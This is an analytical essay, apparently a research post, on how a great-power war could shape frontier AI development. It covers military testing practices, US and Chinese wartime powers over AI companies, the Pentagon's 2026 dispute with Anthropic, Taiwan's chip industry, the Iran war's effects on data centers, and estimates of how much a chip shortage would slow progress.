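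Deadlines often override this incentive, as Scharre shows. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, killed 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Bureaucratic slowness doesn't prevent rushed decisions either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from initial concept to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

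Armed forces also accept a level of accidental death that few companies could survive. Accidents accounted for nearly a third of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. The US Navy's submarine force has strict procedures and a very low accident rate, so militaries can be careful. But Scharre warns that the temptation to cut corners could become "particularly acute in wartime". Horowitz's reassurance also depends on a government having confidence in its nuclear deterrent, which it would be most likely to lose in a great-power war.

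Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, is much more pessimistic. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he predicts that the American national security establishment will repeatedly "lose control of what it creates". He argues that military superiority may deter attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents, and that new technology soon spreads to countries with lower safety standards. He also doubts that having a person approve each decision would help much, because that person usually sees only what the computers show. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he adds that armies cannot fully test for war in advance because the enemy is trying to surprise them.

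The Patriot air defense system's record partly supports both sides. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British jet as hostile and shot it down, killing both crewmen. The US Army responded by ordering its batteries out of automatic mode, as one would expect if the reliability argument is right. But one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes part of the blame for military software accidents to earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors that made operators more likely to fail.

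For frontier AI, Danzig seems closer to the truth. Combat quickly exposes common faults, so soldiers will know within days if a targeting program fails one time in ten. But a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month would not happen in about 96% of three-year wars, and commanders would take its absence as proof of safety. Some of the worst dangers could also arise while a lab is training a model or using it for research, long before any soldier tries it. Armies want obedient AI, but even perfect obedience would not stop a few people from commanding a superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

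Recent American policy also suggests that the incentive to test is weak even without the pressure of a great-power war. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians.

### Would war add much?

Cuts like these suggest a different objection to the pessimists, that the peacetime race may already be so intense that a war would make little difference. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who are alarmed by the peacetime race but don't draw that conclusion themselves.

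Miles Brundage argues, in a collection with Sarah Kreps and others, that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Some company policies even allow this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer is outpacing it. Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed, suggesting that a fast and transparent race could be more stable than a long period of uncertainty. A war might speed up the race, but it would hardly make it more transparent.

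Military spending has changed too. In 2021 Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race, partly because an outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, more than 240 times the previous year's $225 million, according to remarks quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. This is only a request, and it covers drones as well as software.

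Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that mere talk of an arms race with China is already lowering safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the Cold War, when engineers set strict limits on risk during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. Rivalry evidently doesn't have to loosen standards, but Starr's limit was for power stations, and the public has much less say over a secret weapons program.

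The claim that war would change little is more plausible for haste than for secrecy. If competition has already cut a developer's testing from six months to one, war can cut only one more month, though that may be the month when testers catch the worst faults. War could increase secrecy much more, because outsiders still test models and employees can still resign and speak publicly.

It also makes predictions that evidence can test. If war adds little:

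- Safety standards in past weapons programs should have slipped during the rivalry before a war, and not much further once the fighting began.
- Countries now at war, such as Ukraine and Russia, should test military AI about as carefully as similar countries at peace.
- Wartime exemptions from safety rules should change little, because developers were already doing without the precautions.
- Standards should not recover much after a ceasefire if the rivalry continues.

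The pessimists would expect a clear drop in safety when war breaks out. Aschenbrenner's argument implies more pauses and longer testing once a single authority takes over, at least if it has a comfortable lead. If the reliability argument is right, armies at war should quickly fix or withdraw systems that fail often. Many wartime programs began during the war and have no peacetime record, so the fairest comparison is often with similar peacetime work.

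## Could a government at war take over the AI companies?

People who hope for state control and people who fear it both assume that a wartime government could direct the AI companies. The American government could demand a great deal from them within days. Seizing a lab would be harder because no current law clearly covers it, and a seizure couldn't make the researchers do good work.

### American powers, from mildest to strongest

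The main American law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its mildest power is the priority order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that an AI company under such an order would have to serve the government before its other customers, but with the same product. The government regularly uses these orders for defense purchases, including software.

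Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

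Allocation could matter more for frontier AI than any other power in the act. Under the act, facilities include nearly every kind of building except farms, churches and private homes. A few American firms own most of the world's AI computing power, so a president could try to use a handful of orders to move much of it from commercial customers to a single lab, or from training new models to running military ones.

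According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. In the text of the act, this condition applies to controlling the general distribution of a material, so it would restrict nationwide rationing of AI chips more than an order to one lab. It would be easy to satisfy in a war over Taiwan.

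The act's funding powers, in Title III, cover loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In June 2026, President Trump used the DPA to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and missiles. The whole request would cover only about nine months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its recent rate. To replace private investment in AI, the government would need far more money from Congress.

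Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties for anything that results from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But when chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War settled with veterans and asked the government to repay them, the Supreme Court refused. It reasoned in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 provides immunity but not reimbursement. Even so, an AI company ordered to hand over a model it considered unready would have less to fear from lawsuits, and so one less reason to object.

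Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government close or take control of wire-communication facilities once the president proclaims a state or threat of war. It must compensate the owners, and the power lasts until six months after the danger ends. Congress had in mind telephones and telegraphs, which the government had run during the First World War. A court might well decide that training a model isn't communication. But a data center is of little use to customers without network connections, so control of the cables alone would give the government a lot of leverage over AI companies.

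Two other laws allow the government to seize plants. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take over the plant of a company that refuses a priority order for articles or materials the armed forces need. A similar provision in Title 10 of the US Code applies in wartime or when war is imminent, and covers plants that the government could readily convert to making military supplies. Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind, so judges would have to decide whether a trained model is an article and whether a data center is a plant. Seizing a plant also does not conscript its staff, which would require Congress to revive the draft.

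Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals and two recent lapses. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush relied instead on the ordering powers in the two plant-seizure laws, so a lapse need not stop a government at war.

The Defense Production Act's powers to prioritize, allocate and fund will lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the text of the latest extension, which became law in early September as part of a stopgap spending act, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The liability shield will survive because it is one of a few provisions with no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's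 *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit could prevent some threats to use Title I in peacetime, but it would hardly restrain a president at war, who could declare an emergency.

### The limit set by the steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote its rules for major strikes in 1947. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them. His lawyers called the procedure in one of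 those laws too cumbersome for the crisis.

Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI lab solely as commander in chief, without a statute, would probably lose in court. Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, which would also count against the president.

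*Youngstown* does little to restrain a president whom Congress supports, and Congress can move fast in a war. Franklin Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jackson's record suggests that judgments change with the emergency. As attorney general in 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, he defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant where workers were on strike.

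Going to court also takes time. Truman's order stood for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court's decision. American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a company that won its case in eight weeks might already have lost much of its lead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has already had a smaller version of this fight. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted those terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep its two restrictions, but the government refused to accept any, citing national security. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company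 agreed to the new terms by that Friday.

After Anthropic refused, the government went from threatening to compel the company to shutting it out. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate the government's technology. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

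Hegseth had used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to pause the other. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

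The final rulings also conflicted. On August 27 Lin permanently blocked the designation before her, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. She called the government's evidence "slim" but left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose another supplier, MeriTalk reports.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed. The judges rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because they thought the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term,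 not for its views on regulating AI.

Lin saw the government as punishing a critic, while the majority on the D.C. Circuit panel saw it as a customer that couldn't rely on a product. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the designation that the panel upheld was still in force, and Lin's order still blocked the other.

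The April order may be the best clue to how courts would treat an AI company in a great-power war. The judges gave heavy weight to even a regional war, and they would presumably give more to a war with China. But courts don't automatically defer to the government. Lin had ruled for Anthropic weeks earlier, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman while American soldiers were fighting in Korea.

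### An existing model or a new one

Whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) would have worked against Anthropic depends on what the government demanded. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting the company, distinguishes between demanding that a company provide an existing model on new terms and forcing it to retrain the model.

If the Pentagon had demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it was asking for the same model and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions of supply. Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was asking for a new product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein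 thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

Forced retraining is harder to justify. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly require companies to make things they don't ordinarily sell. The government's best argument is that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge rejected because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. But the FBI relied on a weaker law than the act. A company could also argue that its training choices are free speech, which courts have not settled.

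If the Pentagon won the right to use Claude for anything lawful, Claude could still refuse certain tasks because, as the D.C. Circuit noted, Anthropic also trains some restrictions into the model itself. The Pentagon might then have to demand retraining, for which its legal case is weakest.

The government may get what it wants without winning in court. Defying a Defense Production Act order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest while it asks a court for emergency relief. The threat of an order may also be enough. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

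### Control without ownership

These powers make full nationalization mostly unnecessary. A government can write security rules into its contracts and use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power. It can also influence what the labs build next by putting officials on their boards or requiring its approval for large training runs. Congress might have to pass new laws for some of these measures, but the government would not have to buy any part of the companies.

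Government ownership would be much more expensive and disruptive. The Constitution requires just compensation for private property, and the leading labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab also share chips, data centers and staff with the rest of their companies. To take over DeepMind, the government would have to separate it from Google or take responsibility for a search engine and an advertising business as well. Government ownership might also end the competition that helped put American labs ahead.

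Soft nationalization therefore seems more likely. It would probably happen in steps, with officials taking more control each time the danger seemed to grow. This matters for safety because the companies, unlike the merged labs in Aschenbrenner's project, would stay separate. Unless the government stopped them, they would keep racing each other, now with military deadlines.

Even if AI becomes as important to war as its advocates expect, an AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable. Electricity and jet engines also transformed war, yet governments bought them from private industry and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain. If a frontier model becomes a weapon only when an army adds secret data and software, a government can guard those additions without taking over the labs.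 If the model is dangerous as soon as its training ends, the government has a reason to guard the model itself.

Today's models fall in between. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos even though no army has added anything to it. But the company sells the same model to the public, with safeguards, as Fable. Nobody could sell a nuclear warhead that way. Stricter rules on security and access might be enough to protect such a model without the government owning the lab.

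### What coercion could cost

Control could still backfire. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab. The essay sets the legal questions aside, assumes that a determined government will get whatever powers it needs, and imagines what would happen next:

1. The government forces a lab to provide an existing model on its terms. Within months, better ones are available elsewhere.
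2. It gets the latest model, finds that it refuses some military tasks, and compels the lab to retrain it. The lab complies but takes twice as long as usual.
3. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, whose work is to make models behave as intended. Their teams have to reorganize.
4. Investors start to fear that the government will take the company's technology. The lab struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already promised to buy.
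5. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further.

A government that takes over an AI company could end up controlling one that is no longer at the frontier. It can seize chips and copy code, but much of a lab's success depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill and judgment of a few researchers, many of whom are rich enough to quit. They are also hard to replace, even with a lot of money. Meta hired star researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard was writing, still had not caught up.

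If alignment researchers did leave first, coercion would make a lab more reckless as well as slower, because the people most likely to object would be gone.

The real dispute has gone differently so far. Nine months after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had the best public model in the world and was spending more on computing than ever. This is only weak evidence against jhallard's scenario, because Anthropic has not gone through most of its steps. The government never forced the company to retrain anything, and Lin's rulings gave it some protection.

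jhallard also expects the researchers' power to shrink as labs automate their work. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives and a great deal of AI starts to resemble an ordinary defense contractor. METR's evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic suggests that this shift has begun. A patient government could wait for it to finish, but a government at war probably couldn't.

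### Would patriotism keep the researchers?

War might also make researchers more willing to help the government. In 2018, in peacetime, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. During the Second World War, physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly, including refugees from the countries it was meant to defeat.

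After Russia invaded Ukraine, many Ukrainian programmers volunteered for their country's defense, while about 100,000 Russian IT specialists left Russia in 2022, according to Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. Patriotism seems most effective at keeping people working when they believe their own country is under attack. A war over Taiwan might divide staff at American labs, unless it began with a strike on American forces.

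Even researchers who are willing to work for the government can't help if it distrusts them. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born in China, and classified work would require security clearances. In 1950 the American government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Qian left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

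War would also weaken the spiral by leaving people and money with fewer places to go. A researcher who quits one lab gains little by joining another under the same orders, and few would move to the enemy. Investors could still put their money elsewhere, but the government could replace it, as it did in the Second World War when the federal Defense Plant Corporation paid for many new factories. A great-power war would therefore probably prevent most of the resignations and bankruptcies in jhallard's scenario. It would do less to prevent the slower work and lost initiative, because tired researchers can't produce good ideas on command.

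### China's powers

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order a general or partial mobilization if it sees a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. Officials can then requisition civilian equipment and facilities, order companies to switch to military production, and impose controls on telecommunications, energy and information networks.

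The law covers people as well as property. With some exceptions, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform national defense service, which includes supporting military operations. Owners are entitled to compensation if the state damages property it takes, but they may not refuse to hand it over. No Chinese court is likely to stop the country's leaders as the Supreme Court stopped Truman.

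China also uses a form of soft nationalization in peacetime. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, the armed forces are supposed to draw on civilian technology, laboratories and talent while private companies stay private. In practice, state-owned arms makers protect their contracts, and private firms have struggled to get licenses for secret work. In a war, the Chinese government would also have to coordinate dozens of AI developers, far more than Washington would.

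Coercion has done damage in China too. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed, under ordinary regulations rather than wartime powers, and private investment in Chinese startups fell sharply over the next few years. China's AI labs still got close to the frontier, perhaps partly because their researchers can't leave as easily. In 2025 the press reported that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, had to hand in their passports.

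## Would war speed up or slow down AI progress?

Even a government with full control of its AI companies could not speed them up without chips, electricity, data centers, researchers and money. War could cut the supply of all of these, though a determined government could increase some. Whether war would speed up or slow down AI progress depends mostly on whether it damages Taiwan's chip industry. If it does, frontier AI would probably slow down for years, but by less than the loss of chips suggests, because better algorithms now account for much of the progress. A war elsewhere might speed up progress a little.

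### Chips and Taiwan

Taiwan's dominance extends beyond AI chips. According to Bloomberg Economics, it makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations.

TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 that makes some of Nvidia's chips. But AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in 2025 the Arizona chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for that step. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A war in 2027 could therefore stop the supply of American AI chips even if the Arizona plant were undamaged.

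Taiwan's factories could close without a direct hit. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, cyberattacks cut off their utilities, a blockade stops their supplies and exports, and engineers are reluctant to work under siege. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. In its scenario of a blockade without an invasion, output falls by 60%.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip production vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate seems to cover only the loss of TSMC, whose rivals, such as Samsung and Intel, already have factories they could improve. The longer one seems to assume that Taiwan's suppliers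 and engineers would be lost too. A new factory takes years to build, and its staff then have to learn to make chips with few defects, which TSMC does especially well.

Fifteen years seems too long for frontier AI, because AI companies could outbid phone and car makers for whatever chipmaking capacity survived, but 20 months seems too short if Taiwan's engineers are trapped or dead.

Chips already in data centers would keep working, apart from a few that fail each year, but developers would lose the rapid growth in computing power they have come to depend on. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If chip factories had stopped production at the start of that year, the world would have ended it with a third of the computing power it actually had.

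A government could also give a lab chips that other companies were using. If a lab had a tenth of its country's AI chips and the government gave it the rest, its computing power would grow tenfold. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a tenfold increase would equal about 17 months of normal growth. Doubling the lab's chips would equal about five months. The government could do this only once, and it would affect every bank, hospital and shop that relied on those chips.

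The length of the fighting may therefore matter less than the length of the chip shortage. Bloomberg Economics thinks a US-China war over Taiwan could plausibly last a few months. If Taiwan's chip factories survived and reopened afterwards, developers would lose a few months' worth of new chips. If missiles destroyed them in the first week, even a short war would cause a shortage lasting years. A long war between China and India, or between Russia and NATO, might leave Taiwan's factories running throughout.

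### Who would lose more?

A war over Taiwan would hurt both sides' AI industries. According to a LessWrong essay, the United States might keep much of its advantage because it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. But unless they were bombed, Chinese factories would probably keep producing their less competitive chips. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If the American stock stopped growing and the Chinese stock doubled every year, China would catch up in just under three years.

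A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an online discussion, fears that a war could leave both countries with similar computing power, so that neither would have a lead to give up when its AI began to misbehave. A smaller lead would leave less room for precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind in AI, they might want to attack Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips before the Arizona plants made the island less important. But they stress that China's decision about Taiwan will depend mainly on politics, and that it isn't clear whether Xi Jinping believes artificial general intelligence is near.

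### A war that comes before advanced AI

The LessWrong essay argues that a war over Taiwan might break out for reasons that predate AI, before either government takes advanced AI seriously, although many AI forecasters assume such a war would mostly be about AI. In that case, the war would mainly slow AI progress by cutting off chips. When the essay appeared, bettors on the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the first figure a bit high, and complains that forecasters who leave out such a large risk seldom say so.

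The argument is strongest if advanced AI is still many years away. The author concedes that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give it less weight, and the acceleration that METR has since found at Anthropic makes that early timeline more plausible. The US president also says that whoever wins AI wins, so it is hard to describe the US government as inattentive to AI.

The essay also raises the main objection to its own argument, that leaders might realize how important AI is during the war. They might then bomb chip plants and data centers, start secret projects and leave little room for safety research. This would make AI development more dangerous, but not necessarily faster. The essay adds that if both countries sabotaged each other hard enough, they could delay advanced AI significantly. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expects attacks on power grids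 and the collapse of trade to have the same effect.

Leaders who recognized AI's importance late could also move existing chips much faster than they could add new ones. A government that began a crash program in the first month of a war could reassign chips within weeks, but Epoch AI estimates that a new gigawatt data center would take about two years to build. If Taiwan's factories were still closed by then, there would be few chips to put in it.

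### What the war with Iran showed

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 was much smaller than a great-power war, but it put pressure on energy, data centers and investment at the same time. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped.

In early March, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks forced them offline and disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps across the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency described the Bahrain strike as deliberate and accused such centers of supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including its use of Anthropic's Claude, but it is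 not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of it.

These were ordinary cloud centers, so the attacks did little to slow AI research. But they showed how exposed such buildings are, because cooling units and generators stand outside the server halls, and destroying a few of them can shut down the whole site. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that of 7,409 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones through May 6, only 403, or about 5%, got through air defenses. But if each weapon has a 5% chance of hitting its target, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty aimed at the same data center will hit it.

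A great power would have better weapons than Iran and bigger targets. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly three quarters of China's total at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Economics assumes in its war scenario that neither country attacks the other's homeland. If either did, existing chips would be at risk as well as new ones.

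In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that even many more months without shipping through Hormuz would not be "a huge deal" for AI, unless the war escalated dramatically. The strait's closure had disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips and their memory, get 30–40% of their electricity from gas.

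AI chips are so profitable, however, that their makers could easily pay more for power. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. Data centers use more electricity but could also absorb higher prices. A year's power for one H100 costs about $1,000, while renting out the chip brings in more than $15,000. Higher prices were therefore more likely to stop plans for new data centers in Europe and Asia than to close existing ones. The United States, which produces more gas than it uses, was largely protected from the price increases.

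Helium was the other worry, because chip factories use it to cool silicon wafers and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users for it. It thought the biggest direct effect might be on investment from the Gulf states, which provide tens of billions of dollars a year for AI. That is a small share of the more than $1 trillion a year that the industry may soon spend.

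The forecast has held up well for chips. In late October, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips was still doubling about every nine months. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the AI chips it shipped for Google. These figures fairly test the forecast only for the months when the strait stayed closed, and a boom in demand could have hidden some damage. Epoch AI also found hints that growth in new capacity has slowed, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

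The forecast for the Gulf is harder to judge. Soliman found in May that the Gulf states were continuing with their AI plans and that the investment firm Brookfield was proceeding with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar. Soliman also found that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended, which fits Epoch AI's view that investors' worries mattered more than the physical damage.

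The war with Iran is weak evidence about a war over Taiwan. It raised the price of things that AI companies could afford at almost any price, whereas a war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make their chips, leaving companies unable to buy those chips at any price.

### Money

A great-power war would put much more strain on the AI industry's finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by the five big American data center owners would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they must borrow or draw on savings, and war tends to make lenders cautious.

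Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would reduce output in the first year by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 9.6% worldwide. The loss could be larger if AI stocks crashed and companies stopped investing. A government could replace the lost private investment, but chips might be scarcer than money in a war over Taiwan. Money would matter more in a long war elsewhere, when chips were still available but AI companies had to compete with the government for loans.

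### Researchers, and the experience of Russia and Ukraine

Laboratories lose researchers in wartime because some are drafted, some emigrate, and some resign when governments use too much force. A government can exempt programmers from the draft, as Russia did in 2022, but a war also closes borders. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. A war with China would cut American labs off from their best source of recruits and cut Chinese labs off from American training and ideas.

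Russia shows how badly war can set back a country's AI development. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had two serious AI developers, the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber. Nvidia and TSMC soon stopped selling to Russia, and many programmers left. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a few units abroad. These became Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company that now rents computing power to Microsoft. As a result, some of the people and money that might have advanced Russian AI now help American companies. Yandex and Sber still release their own chatbots, but these are not at the frontier, and some Russian developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

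Ukraine had many good programmers but no frontier AI lab before the war, and it has not built one since. Its engineers have concentrated on drones and other weapons, which they have developed impressively fast. Soliman notes that Ukraine's defense technology industry has grown under Russian bombardment and that Western defense firms have expanded there. But Ukraine chose to base its national language model on Google's open Gemma model.

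In both countries, the war sped up the use of AI on the battlefield but did not bring the next generation of frontier models any closer. Neither country is a good stand-in for the United States or China. Russia was already behind in 2022 and might have fallen further behind anyway, because few countries could match what American and Chinese companies have spent since then. But Russia's experience shows that urgent military demand cannot make up for a lack of chips and the loss of skilled people.

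### How much would a chip shortage slow progress?

Effective compute makes it possible to do a rough calculation. Suppose computing power grows threefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms sixfold. Effective compute then grows 3 × 6 = 18-fold a year. If a war stops the growth in chips, algorithms have to provide the whole 18-fold gain alone. Because growth multiplies, the time this takes is a ratio of logarithms:

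ln 18 / ln 6 ≈ 1.61 years, or about 19 months.

A year's progress would therefore take 19 months. If the shortage also left researchers with too few chips for experiments, and the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress halved, the same progress would take about 39 months.

Epoch AI's current figures are higher. It estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithms and data together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how long a peacetime year's progress would take under each assumption.

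| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Chip growth stops | Algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6× | 19 months | 39 months |
| 5× | 10× (best guess) | 20 months | 41 months |
| 5× | 2× (low) | 40 months | 80 months |
| 5× | 50× (high) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 2.5× | 10× | 17 months | 34 months |

The last row uses the growth in newly sold chips, which is slower than the growth in training compute because developers have also been training for longer and using more chips in each run. They could keep doing both for a while after the factories closed. Some new chips would probably arrive too. In the threefold example, if a country received a quarter of the new chips it expected, its stock would grow by half, and a year's progress would take about 16 months.

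The results depend much more on algorithms than on chips. If algorithms provide a share *a* of all progress, then without new chips, the progress normally made in a year would take 12/*a* months. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, suggests a share of perhaps 60% or 80%, which gives 20 or 15 months.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

The calculation treats chips and algorithms as separate, but researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A government that needed chips to run military models would be tempted to take them from experiments, since customers would not lose service.

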